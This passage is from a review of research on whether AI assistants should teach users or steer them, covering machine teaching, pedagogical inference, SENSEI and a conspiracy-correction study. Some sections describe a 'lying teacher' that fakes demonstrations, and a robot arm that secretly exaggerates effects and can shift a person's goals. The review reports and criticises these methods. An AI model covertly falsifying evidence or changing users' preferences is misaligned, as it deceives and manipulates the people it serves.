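If the user thinks there might also be a constant offset, so that the distance is k times the push plus b, the same demonstration shows only that k + b = 2. A user who has always believed in one metre per unit can keep that belief and conclude that the cart also rolls one extra metre each time. To move the cart six metres, they will then push 5, and it will travel ten. A second demonstration, in which a push of 3 moves the cart six metres, rules this out. Two more units of push produced four more metres, so k is 2 and b is 0. This matches Liu and Zhu's figures of one demonstration without an offset and two with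 one.

Both calculations assume that the user gives up the old belief as soon as it fails to fit. Many people will treat one surprising result as partly a fluke. Zhu and colleagues analyse a ridge learner whose estimate is always pulled towards zero, and the same algebra covers a user whose estimate is pulled towards the old belief of one metre per unit:

estimate = (x · y + λ · 1) / (x² + λ)

Here x is the push in the demonstration, y is the distance the user sees the cart travel, and λ is the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, a push of 1 that moves the cart two metres moves the user's estimate only to 1.5. To bring the estimate to 2 with a single push of 1, the assistant would have to fake a distance of three metres. Zhu and colleagues call this a lying teacher and say it may raise ethical questions in education.

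An honest assistant can use a harder push. A single push of 6 sends the cart twelve metres and brings the estimate to 1.97. The assistant would need 36 demonstrations with pushes of 1 to get equally close, because a small push produces a small discrepancy that is easier to dismiss.

### When the learner knows about the teacher

Most machine teaching assumes a learner who doesn't know that anyone chose the examples. People often do know, and can learn something from the choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations:

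P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) · P(h′)

In the first equation, the teacher wants to convey belief h and favours examples d that would make the learner confident in h. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and at very high values the teacher picks only the best. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule, where the sum runs over every belief h′ the learner considers. For each belief, the learner asks how likely a helpful teacher would be to show this example if that belief were true.

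Each equation contains the other, so one way to solve them is to start with a learner who ignores the teacher, work out what the teacher would do, update the learner, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

Suppose that either only sealed containers burst in a microwave, or all containers do. A learner thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and the teacher is allowed to show only containers that burst. The teacher shows a sealed jar bursting.

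A literal learner assumes someone picked a container without regard to which belief was true and then reported what happened. A sealed jar would burst under either belief, so the learner's probability for "only sealed" stays at 0.50.

A learner who considers how the teacher chose the example can infer more. If only sealed containers burst, the teacher had to show a sealed one. If all containers burst, the teacher could have shown an open one, which would have ruled out "only sealed". According to the first equation, the teacher in that case weights each option by how confident it would make the literal learner in "all burst", which is 0.5 for a sealed jar and 1 for an open bowl. The teacher would therefore show a sealed jar only one time in three. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "only sealed" rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

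In the next round, the teacher knows that the learner reasons like this. Showing a sealed jar would now leave the learner only 0.25 confident that all containers burst, so a teacher who wants to convey "all burst" is even less likely to show one.

| Round of reasoning | Chance of showing a sealed jar if all containers burst | Learner's probability for "only sealed" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | not considered | 0.50 |
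| 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 in 7 | 0.88 |

The odds in favour of "only sealed" start at 1 and rise by two each round, to 3, 5, 7 and so on, so a learner who could continue indefinitely would become certain. The learner grows more confident only because the teacher could have shown the open bowl and didn't. If the kitchen had contained only sealed jars, this extra confidence would be unjustified.

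A learner can learn something from how an example was selected even without a helpful teacher. If someone draws at random from the containers that burst, and sealed and open ones are equally common, drawing a sealed jar should raise the probability of "only sealed" to 0.67. Shafto and colleagues call this kind of selection *strong sampling*, and they call the literal learner's assumption *weak sampling*. An experiment has to rule out both as explanations to show that people reason about a teacher's intentions.

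The theory also applies to demonstrations of a task. An assistant that is only performing the cart task pushes 3 and stops at six metres, whereas one that is teaching may choose a push that makes the rule more obvious. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people changed their demonstrations when teaching, in ways a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Standard algorithms that infer a goal from behaviour also learned better from these demonstrations than from ordinary performance.

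### Rectangles, lines and switches

Shafto and colleagues tested their equations in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 73 students played a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Eighteen of them began as teachers, who saw the rectangle and chose points to help a learner find it. Each point was marked as inside or outside the rectangle. When teachers had two points to choose, 87 per cent of the inside points were in corners, after adjusting for area. Of the outside points, 97 per cent were in the band closest to the rectangle's edge. Both preferences match the theory and would not result from choosing points at random.

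The students then saw pairs of points and drew the rectangle they thought was right. Those who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with the points in opposite corners. Students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, didn't. A learner needs six points, four outside and two inside, to be certain of a rectangle, so guessing it from two takes four fewer. But the researchers had placed the learners' points in preset patterns, so the experiment measured what learners assume about teachers, not whether they find the right rectangle sooner.

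The second experiment separated the examples from the story about them. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 lines between 8 and 22 millimetres long and chose three to teach someone the range of lengths. Nearly half chose a short one, a medium one and a long one. Three lines drawn at random would usually all have been medium.

Another 84 people saw three lines and judged whether new lines belonged with them. Half saw lines that a teacher had picked and half saw random lines. In each half, the researchers told some people the truth about where the lines came from and told others the opposite. People who thought a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of new ones, whether or not one had. Strong sampling can't explain this because it leaves out the teacher's intentions. People who saw random lines but believed a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest range. They apparently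 mistook the shortest and longest of the three lines for deliberate markers of the limits.

The third experiment used 86 students and sets of three switches, some of which turned on others. A teacher could flip two switches, or the same switch twice, to show a learner how the three were connected. The teachers' choices correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.94 or higher for each of three arrangements.

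Some demonstrations were ambiguous. If a teacher flips switch 1 twice and all three switches come on both times, switch 1 might control both of the others, or it might control switch 2, which controls switch 3. A teacher who wanted to convey the chain would have flipped switch 2 to show that switch 3 followed. People who thought they were learning from a teacher leaned towards the first arrangement, as the theory predicts.

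Other demonstrations included a surprise, such as a switch that worked once and then failed. Only students who had earlier played the teacher drew the predicted conclusion from these. Across all four tests, students who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, while the other students showed only two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that working out what a teacher would have done is demanding, and that people who have just taught can rely on memory instead. An assistant therefore can't count on a first-time user to notice what its choice of example implies.

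### Learners with limited memory

Two examples, one on each side of a boundary, are perfect for a learner that remembers them exactly. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) calculated which examples would be best for a learner with a more human memory.

They used a model in which people sort new things by comparing them with remembered examples. For two categories, the probability of answering "category 1" is

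(b + S₁)^γ / [(b + S₁)^γ + (b + S₂)^γ]

S₁ and S₂ are the total similarities of the new item to the remembered examples in each category, and b is background noise. The number γ represents how much of their memory people can use when deciding. Suppose the evidence favours category 1 by 6 to 5. With γ at 4.8, the value that best fitted earlier human data, the learner answers "category 1" 71 per cent of the time. With γ ten times as high, the learner almost always gives that answer.

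The task was to sort lines into a short and a long category. A computer searched for the best 20 training lines for each learner. For the limited learner, the best set had each category in a tight clump far from the boundary. The unlimited learner did equally well with any set in which the nearest line from each category was the same distance from the boundary, so the researchers also tried a set clumped right next to the boundary and one spread evenly outwards from it.

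| Training set | Predicted error, limited memory | Predicted error, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread out | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Random lines | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| Clumps next to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |

The categories overlapped, so even a perfect learner would make 21.6 per cent errors.

Patil and colleagues then randomly assigned 600 people to the four training sets and tested everyone on the same 60 lines. People trained on the far clumps or the spread-out lines did better than those trained on random lines, while people trained on the clumps next to the boundary did significantly worse. They did worse because they couldn't keep the two borderline lengths apart in memory, though 97 per cent of people could tell them apart side by side.

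Some lines in the random set were labeled with the wrong category because the categories overlapped, while the lines in the chosen sets were all labeled correctly. That may explain part of why the better sets worked better, but not why the borderline clumps failed, since their labels were correct too. The computer's first choice didn't do significantly better than the spread-out lines, so the experiment supports keeping examples away from the boundary more than it supports any exact arrangement.

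### Where human teachers start

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable, then held up one photograph at a time and told the robot whether the object was graspable. They were asked to use as few photographs as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know this.

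None of the 31 people started with the two cards on either side of the boundary, the recommended start under teaching dimension. Twenty started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. They used about eight cards on average. Fourteen alternated between clear cases of both kinds, typically working inwards towards the boundary, fourteen moved along the ruler in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects and explained them in words.

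Starting with clear cases makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A squirrel and a toothbrush, for example, differ in size, colour, softness and whether they are alive. Khan and colleagues describe a learner that picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit the examples so far. If the first two cards are nearly equal in graspability, few graspability rules separate them, so the learner will probably pick a rule based on an irrelevant feature. If the cards are far apart in graspability, many such rules fit, and the learner is more likely to pick one, even if its cut-off is somewhat wrong.

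On a scale from 0 to 1 with the boundary in the middle, the best graspable card to show is at

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

and the best ungraspable one is at 1 − a. Here c measures how many irrelevant rules still fit. With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and both cards belong at the boundary. With ten features in all, nine of them irrelevant, c averages 3 for the first pair, and the cards belong at 0.94 and 0.06. Further cards quickly rule out irrelevant features, because their values are unlikely to keep lining up with the answers. By the fourth pair, c averages about 0.03 and the best positions are about 0.61 and 0.39.

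If the explanation is right, people should start at the boundary when only one feature can vary. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) reports a follow-up with plain lines that differed only in length. This time, 56 per cent of teachers started at the boundary.

A teacher with complete control could also match the irrelevant features, by showing two objects that differ only in graspability. This is rarely possible with photographs of real things, but it is easy with text. In *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017), 39 people taught rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by making up their own examples. They often wrote a string that followed the rule, such as 12345, and then changed it slightly to break the rule, as in 1234. The example that followed the rule usually came first. These teachers could start with examples at the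 rule's boundary because the two strings were otherwise almost identical.

### What people gain from chosen examples

The experiments provide good evidence that well-chosen examples teach people more than the same number of random ones. It is less clear which examples are best. For people, they are often clear cases, and borderline cases can work worse than random examples.

There is much less evidence that a very small number of examples is enough. Everyone in the study by Patil and colleagues saw 20 examples, and the teachers in Khan and colleagues' study used about eight cards when two would be enough in theory. Neither experiment tested whether people learn more from a couple of chosen examples than from a larger number of random ones.

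Ouyang and Frank came closer to showing what a few examples can do. They gave each teacher's 1 to 13 example strings to ten new people, who had to guess the rule. Many succeeded, though success varied considerably between rules and between teachers, and the study didn't compare the teachers' examples with random strings. Some learners also considered rules that the teachers can't have expected. A few who saw correct postcodes thought the digits had to be in increasing order. The teaching dimension covers only the beliefs on the teacher's list, so a person with other ideas may need more examples.

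In the same study, a program that assumed a helpful teacher generally did better on these examples than one that didn't, in one case assigning the right rule a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.25. There was no advantage with α at 1, the value Shafto and colleagues use. The program had only three rules to choose from each time, so the figures are weak evidence about people, who choose from an open-ended list of rules.

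People can reach the 1/2ⁿ rate only if they know how to ask good questions, which an assistant might try to teach them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested a language model's explanations of how to choose informative examples. One group received these explanations, another received short ones by human experts, and a control group worked alone. All three groups got visual feedback on their answers. The language model's explanations did not improve people's choice of examples or help them transfer the skill to new problems.

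Researchers also know little about what makes an example good for people when choosing typical examples means giving up variety. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) notes that both adults and children favour varied examples when teaching others about animals, but that there has been little systematic work on how people make this trade-off.

### What a lesson suggests is not there

The reasoning that makes two examples so informative can also mislead. A learner who assumes that a helpful teacher would have shown everything that matters may conclude that anything the teacher left out doesn't exist.

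In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues derived this prediction from the same equations and tested it on 85 preschool children. They built a toy from coloured pipes and gave it four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and had a mirror inside a tube. One group watched an adult say "This is how my toy works!" and make it squeak. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult then broke off because she had forgotten to do something. A third saw an adult who seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The adult then invited all the children to find out how the toy worked.

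| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Different actions tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had the full lesson played for less time, tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children saw the same squeak and heard the same words, but the adult's departure gave them a reason to think she hadn't finished. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson to another child, but not after overhearing one to an adult, who might need to know different things.

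The lesson is efficient if the teacher wants children to learn that the toy squeaks. But when an assistant shows a user one way to do something, the user may stop looking for better ones. These results come from preschoolers playing with a toy, and how far they apply to adults using software is an open question.

According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* (2017), a review of research on teaching, direct verbal instruction probably leads by default to the closest copying and the least experimentation, but teachers can weaken this effect by making their intentions clear. In one example, children were more likely to copy pointless steps after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

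The order of events can matter too. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of the toy experiment with 148 preschoolers in Hungary and added a group who explored first. As soon as one of these children found a function, the adult said, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and let the child continue.

Children who got the usual demonstration and lesson tried 4.4 different actions afterwards. Those who found the function themselves before hearing the same lesson tried 5.8, close to the roughly 6.1 in the two groups that had no lesson. Both groups that heard the lesson spent over half of their time on the function it taught, so the children who explored first also took in the lesson.

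The replication was only partial. Total playing time did not differ between groups, and the number of functions found did not differ significantly in the main analysis, although children who had the demonstration did find fewer than children who simply played. The adult could praise a discovery only after a child made one, and the researchers replaced ten children who were unwilling to explore the toy or couldn't find anything. The results for exploring first therefore describe only children who made a discovery.

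## Assistants that find a misconception and correct it

A user who thinks the cart moves one metre per unit of push, when it actually moves two, gets every trip wrong, so a steering assistant has to halve every push for as long as the user rides. An assistant that teaches the user the correct distance has to succeed only once, and the user can then plan trips with the assistant switched off or on another cart of the same kind. The main argument for teaching is that one false belief causes many errors, so correcting it also prevents errors in situations the assistant never encounters.

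Hiranaka and colleagues use the example of a novice microwaving an egg to argue that correcting a misconception can help users beyond the immediate task. Telling the novice to use a pot helps only with that egg, while explaining that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell full of liquid also gives them a reason to pierce potatoes and vent closed containers.

This strategy works only if the assistant corrects the right belief. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) notes that earlier models of teaching generally assume that the teacher knows the student's starting beliefs. An assistant usually has to infer those beliefs, often only from what the person does.

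### Diagnosing students from their steps

*Inverse planning* is the standard method of inferring beliefs from actions. Rafferty and colleagues developed their version to diagnose students. Besides the spaceship task, they tried it on 127 students playing a cell biology game, in which players buy mitochondria and chloroplasts to keep a microbe alive. The program inferred from the purchases how many of each a student thought best, and these inferred beliefs predicted scores on a later test of the content. Students who appeared to favor moderate numbers scored best, which makes sense because the microbe needs both parts but wastes resources on extra ones. In a longer paper, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), the method inferred people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did.

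The group then turned to algebra. A student who goes from x + 3 = 8 to x = 8 + 3 has probably moved a term without changing its sign, and one who turns 3(x + 2) into 3x + 2 has multiplied only the first term. The program reads every line of a student's solutions and estimates how reliably the student applies each rule.

*Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2016) tested whether a good diagnosis leads to better lessons. Adults solved 24 equations online. In a second session they watched a video and practised one skill, which was either their weakest according to the program or one picked at random. In a third session they solved 24 more equations. The 164 people who finished improved from 12.4 correct answers to 16.6 on average, but those who got the targeted lesson did not improve reliably more than those who got the random one.

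One explanation is that many participants had nothing to gain from targeting. About 35 per cent had already mastered every skill and 14 per cent had mastered none, so one lesson was roughly as suitable as another. Among the remaining 51 per cent, the targeted lesson raised scores by 5.3 equations and the random one by 3.0 (p < 0.05). However, the researchers chose this subgroup after seeing the overall result, and the difference was no longer significant when they set a slightly higher bar for mastery (p = 0.07).

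Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2020) report that the program's assessments agreed with those of experienced teachers. But the program can find only the errors its designers included, and they would have to draw up a new list for each subject. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of this work with a program that proposes its own model of how a person's beliefs and goals lead to their actions, and adjusts it as needed.

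A longer list of possible false beliefs doesn't help an assistant when the user's error has another cause. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) simulates agents that know exactly how their world works but still make errors because of mistakes about the goal, limited planning or faulty execution. A program that considers only false beliefs will attribute each of these errors to one and give the user a lesson they don't need.

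An assistant can also infer what someone believes by tracking what they have had a chance to see. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, simulate a parent who comes home after the children have moved most of the things in the house. A robot follows the parent and estimates which objects have been in view, based on the parent's position, the direction they faced and the location of the walls. If something has moved and the parent hasn't seen it since, they presumably still believe it is in the old place. When the parent decides to cook, a language model picks out the misplaced objects that matter for cooking, and the robot can mention only those before the parent makes any mistake. But the robot tracks only beliefs about where things are, so it would not discover that someone misunderstands how the oven works.

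### SENSEI: locate the gap, then describe it

Hiranaka and colleagues built a system called SENSEI that diagnoses and corrects beliefs about how a task works. They define good help by its effect on later tasks:

choose the guidance that minimises E[ Regret( π(task, K_after), π(task, K_expert) ) ]

The average E runs over future tasks. K_after is what the person believes after the guidance, K_expert is what an expert believes, and π is the behaviour that follows from those beliefs. *Regret* is how much worse the person does than the expert. In the cart example, regret could be the distance by which the user misses, so an uncorrected user has a regret of six metres on a six-metre trip and ten on a ten-metre one. Steering the current trip perfectly does not reduce regret on future trips.

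An assistant can't observe all of a person's future tasks, so SENSEI aims to reduce the number of differences between the person's knowledge and the expert's. Someone with no differences has no regret. Otherwise, as the researchers acknowledge, the number of differences may not match the amount of regret, because some differences cause much more regret than others.

To count the differences, they divide knowledge of a task into components and write each one in a formal language that planning programs can read. Their breakfast task has 26 components, such as which jar contains salt and what a metal brush does to a pan. To simulate a student with a misconception, they change one component and use a planning program to work out what the student would do. For example, a student who mixes up the labels for salt and sugar makes a sweet omelette.

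SENSEI then diagnoses the student in two steps:

1. A neural network compares the student's actions with an expert's and estimates, for each component, the probability that the student has it wrong. It flags a component if this probability exceeds 50 per cent at any point in the task.
2. A second network starts from the expert's version of each flagged component and edits it into the version the student seems to believe. It leaves the other components alone.

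The researchers trained SENSEI on students with one misconception each and tested it on students with two or three. Multiple misconceptions are harder to find because one can disguise the effects of another, so the researchers blended the data of pairs of students during training and taught SENSEI to find both misconceptions. Without this step, the share of misconceptions it found in the breakfast task fell from 76 to 22 per cent.

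In the results below, *recall* is the share of real misconceptions that SENSEI found and described correctly, and *precision* is the share of its diagnoses that were right. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Task | SENSEI recall | SENSEI precision | SENSEI F1 | Informed guessing F1 | GPT-5.2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
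| Overcooked | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Rover (a planetary vehicle) | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B did no better than GPT-5.2 on any task. The language models did poorly partly because they had to write their diagnoses in the formal language. When the researchers judged only the explanations in ordinary words, GPT-5.2's scores rose, but only to 0.16, 0.19 and 0.02.

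A larger reason may be that SENSEI had learned from its training which components could be faulty. In Overcooked, only 7 of the 51 ever were, but the language models had to consider all 51. Even informed guessing, a baseline that picked at random from the components that had been faulty in the training data, easily beat GPT-5.2. The simulations therefore show that SENSEI can separate combined misconceptions when it has already seen each one on its own, but not that it can recognise a new one.

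Language models do far better with training and a short list of possible answers. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a competition in which more than 1,850 teams built models to label the thinking behind maths answers by pupils aged 9 to 14. The models read each pupil's answer and written explanation, and could make three guesses. A correct label earned 1 point on the first guess, 0.5 on the second and 0.33 on the third. The best entries averaged above 0.948, so they were usually right the first time.

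However, the training and test data used the same 15 questions, and teams could limit their guesses to misconceptions that pupils had already shown on each question. The Learning Agency warns that the results may not carry over to new material. Like the algebra program, these systems are good at recognising misconceptions that people have already catalogued.

### Twenty cooks with missing instructions

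Hiranaka and colleagues also tested SENSEI on 20 people, who made soup in a version of Overcooked. The researchers set up the game so that each person had two gaps in their knowledge. Some people didn't know that pressing "A" opens a locked door, some didn't know that tomatoes or dishes need a special, careful pick-up, and some faced a serving counter disguised as an ordinary one, with a decoy serving counter elsewhere. Everyone played once, read the tips SENSEI chose for them, and played again.

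SENSEI found about 90% of the gaps (recall 0.895), but almost half of its diagnoses were wrong (precision 0.555). People reported 1.90 helpful tips per session and 1.64 unhelpful ones. They still rated the tips 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness and only 2.27 for annoyance. The overlap between their plans and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844, measured as the number of steps in both plans divided by the number in either.

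Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because nobody played the second round without tips. The study also had no group in which an assistant steered users by opening the doors or carrying the tomatoes carefully itself, so it can't show whether teaching works better than steering.

It would also have been useful to compare SENSEI with a printed list of tips. The researchers had written six tips in advance, one for each gap they might create. Giving everyone all six would have produced a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, with four unnecessary tips per person. SENSEI left out about two of those four but missed roughly one gap in ten. That might be a good trade in a task with hundreds of possible tips, but with six it is a small gain for a complicated system.

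The gaps were also easier to correct than most misconceptions. Someone who hasn't heard about the "A" key is missing a fact and has no reason to resist a tip that supplies it. VanLehn's pupils, by contrast, believed in a subtraction method that had worked for them before. Among the cooks' gaps, only the one about the decoy counter involved a false belief.

Finally, SENSEI's objective is to improve behaviour on future tasks, but both rounds used the same soup task. The study therefore didn't test whether a corrected belief helps in situations the assistant never sees, which is the main argument for teaching. The paper reports that SENSEI corrected 90 per cent of misconceptions, but this figure is recall, which measures how often the system identified the right gap. The researchers did not test what people believed afterwards.

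### A robot arm that exaggerates

SENSEI teaches in words, which are less useful for someone learning how a machine feels to control. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot designed to teach through the person's experience of controlling it.

They describe learning as a *dynamical system*, meaning something whose next state follows from its earlier states and from what happens to it. The changing state here is the person's internal model:

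θ(t+1) = f( θ(0), what the person has seen, what the person has done )

θ(t) is what the person believes at time t, for instance how strongly the arm responds to a command. The function f is the person's way of learning. Some people may learn a little from every surprise, and others only from big ones. Tian and colleagues did not choose a formula for f. They recorded 12 people learning to control a robot arm without help, and trained a neural network to find the changing beliefs that would best explain what these people did.

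Once the robot can predict how experience changes a belief, it can plan which experience to provide. Tian and colleagues give it this reward at each step:

reward = −(θ − θ*)² − (u − u_person)²

θ* is the truth, u_person is the person's command and u is the command the robot carries out. The first term penalises the gap between the person's belief and the truth, and the second penalises interference. The robot carries out the average of the person's command and its own, which is a form of *shared control*, an arrangement in which the executed action combines or replaces the user's input with the machine's.

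Under this reward, exaggerating can increase the assistant's total reward. Suppose the stubborn user, whose estimate rises only from 1 to 1.5 when a push of 1 moves the cart two metres, always pushes 1. If the assistant does nothing, their estimate goes to 1.5, then 1.67, then 1.75, and slowly approaches 2. The penalties, which are the squared gaps between the estimate and 2, add up to 0.25 after one push, 0.36 after two and about 0.64 in the long run. If the assistant secretly boosts the first push to 1.5, the cart rolls three metres and the estimate goes straight to 2. The only penalty is then 0.5², or 0.25, for the boost.

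In simulations, the robot usually stopped intervening once the person's belief was close to the truth. The exception was a simulated person who ignored small surprises while learning to control an arm. This person's belief never became fully accurate, so the robot kept intervening.

Ten people then guided the real arm around a diamond by pointing a finger at a webcam, while software gave the arm a consistent bias in one direction. Each person used a teaching robot with one bias and an ordinary robot with another, in varying order, for three attempts of about a minute each. The teaching robot began by exaggerating the bias. People's own commands were closer to the best commands for the true arm with the teaching robot than with the ordinary one (p = 0.001).

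The participants didn't rate their performance or understanding significantly higher with the teaching robot. In the Lunar Lander study, players felt they understood the physics better with an assistant that had taught them nothing. Together, the two studies suggest that people are poor judges of whether an assistant has taught them something.

The result is promising for such a small study, but it comes from commands that people gave while the robot was still blending its own commands with theirs. Tian and colleagues didn't test people on the arm with the teaching switched off. They also couldn't observe beliefs directly, so people may have learned to compensate for the bias without understanding it more accurately.

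### Is altered experience still teaching?

The exaggerating robot counts as teaching under the definition used here, because it is meant to bring the person's belief closer to the truth. But its method looks more like steering, because it changes what the person's commands do without telling them, like the assistant that halves the cart user's pushes, and it fails the visibility test.

Boosting the cart also gives the user false evidence, making it a physical version of the "lying teacher" in the theory of machine teaching. The lie leads to a true belief only if the assistant has correctly judged how stubborn the user is. A user who takes the demonstration at face value will conclude that the cart moves three metres per unit. On their next six-metre trip, they will push 2 and stop at four metres. An honest demonstration would have taught this user the correct number.

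So altered experience seems best described as covert teaching. A driving instructor who exaggerates a skid on a practice track, and tells the student so, does much the same thing openly. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether their method would still work if the robot announced the exaggeration. People might learn less from an effect they know is exaggerated.

A robot can use the same mathematics to change what a person wants. In two further simulations, Tian and colleagues let θ stand for the person's goal or preferences. In one, a person steers the arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has enough room. In the other, the person prefers to move the arm straight to a cup, although the robot has information that coming down from above is more likely to succeed.

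This time the robot's reward depended only on completing the task and interfering little, not on the person's beliefs. The robot still interfered strongly at the start, the simulated person came to agree with its choice, and it needed to help less from then on. A robot that assumed people never change their minds interfered too weakly to persuade the person, and eventually stopped interfering and followed their commands.

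The tray example is fairly harmless because the person presumably wants a tray with room in it, and the robot could tell them which one. Tian and colleagues note that one could describe the person's real goal as fixed and only the subgoal as changing. But the calculation doesn't distinguish between correcting an oversight and replacing a preference. In both simulations, the researchers assumed that the robot knew best, and the influence arose because a person who agrees with the robot is easier to assist. An assistant with a less suitable target could change people's goals for the same reason.

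### Whether entrenched beliefs yield

Few people are attached to their beliefs about a robot arm. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many researchers have thought that people hold them for reasons largely unrelated to evidence. Most of these theories are not about the effects of the believer's own actions, so they are not part of an internal model in the narrow sense, but they test whether an assistant can correct a belief that someone is motivated to defend.

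*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) follows up on experiments that the three researchers published in 2024. In those experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a language model then argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, unusually large effects for a correction, and the change was still present two months later.

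The new experiments, with 2,193 people in total, tested what caused the change. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation with evidence | 10.9 |
| 1 | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
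| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation with evidence | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used analogies, stories, and appeals to think about the people affected by the events. The other differences were too small to detect reliably, since the experiment could pick up only gaps of about six or seven points or more. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 0.88 standard deviations compared with the unrelated one, and the single message lowered it by 0.69.

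Belief fell even among the fifth of participants who started out most certain. Among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, it fell 9.8 points more than in the control group, compared with 14.7 points more for everyone else. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Among people whose friends and family largely shared the belief, it fell about seven points more than in the control group.

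Deference to a machine doesn't seem to explain these results. People with little trust in AI still changed their beliefs substantially. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which the effect was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

Most of these people did not abandon their belief. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, still above the midpoint of the scale. About 23 per cent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group. The 2026 experiments measured belief straight after the conversation, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from the 2024 study. All of these figures are self-reported beliefs, and someone might lower a rating by 15 points without changing their behaviour.

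The most useful finding for the design of teaching assistants may be that warning people the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. There was therefore no obvious need for the kind of concealment that the robot arm relied on. These assistants also avoided much of SENSEI's difficulty by asking people what they believed and why. An assistant could ask the cart's user how far they expect a push of 6 to take them. Asking works less well for the cooks in the soup game, who couldn't have reported that they were missing a fact about a door.

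## The mixed position: teach when the gain repays the cost

On the mixed view, neither teaching nor steering is better in general, and an assistant should compare the drawbacks of each over the time the user will keep doing the task. A halved push is enough for someone who will ride the cart once, but someone who will ride it every day for years would probably be better off with a demonstration.

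Suppose teaching imposes a burden c once, while steering imposes a burden s on every use. After n uses, steering has imposed a total of n·s, so teaching is less of a burden once n is greater than c/s. If a demonstration takes 30 seconds and each halved push is equivalent to losing 2 seconds, the demonstration makes up for the time it took after 15 trips.

An assistant rarely knows how many trips are left. As Noti and colleagues point out, a discount factor can represent this uncertainty. If there is always a probability δ that the user will make another trip, the expected number of trips is 1/(1 − δ), and teaching is worthwhile when

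c < s / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the assistant can expect ten trips. Steering would take 20 seconds in all, less than the demonstration, so the assistant should steer. If δ is 0.95, it can expect twenty trips and steering would take 40 seconds, so it should teach. Teaching becomes the better choice when δ rises above about 0.93.

If the lesson works only half the time, the assistant still has to steer half of its users afterwards, and the break-even point doubles to 30 trips. It rises further if users forget what they learned.

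Education researchers call a similar problem the *assistance dilemma*. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes it as the tension between supporting students and withholding help so that they learn, and cites work on it from 2007 onwards.

### What goes into the two costs

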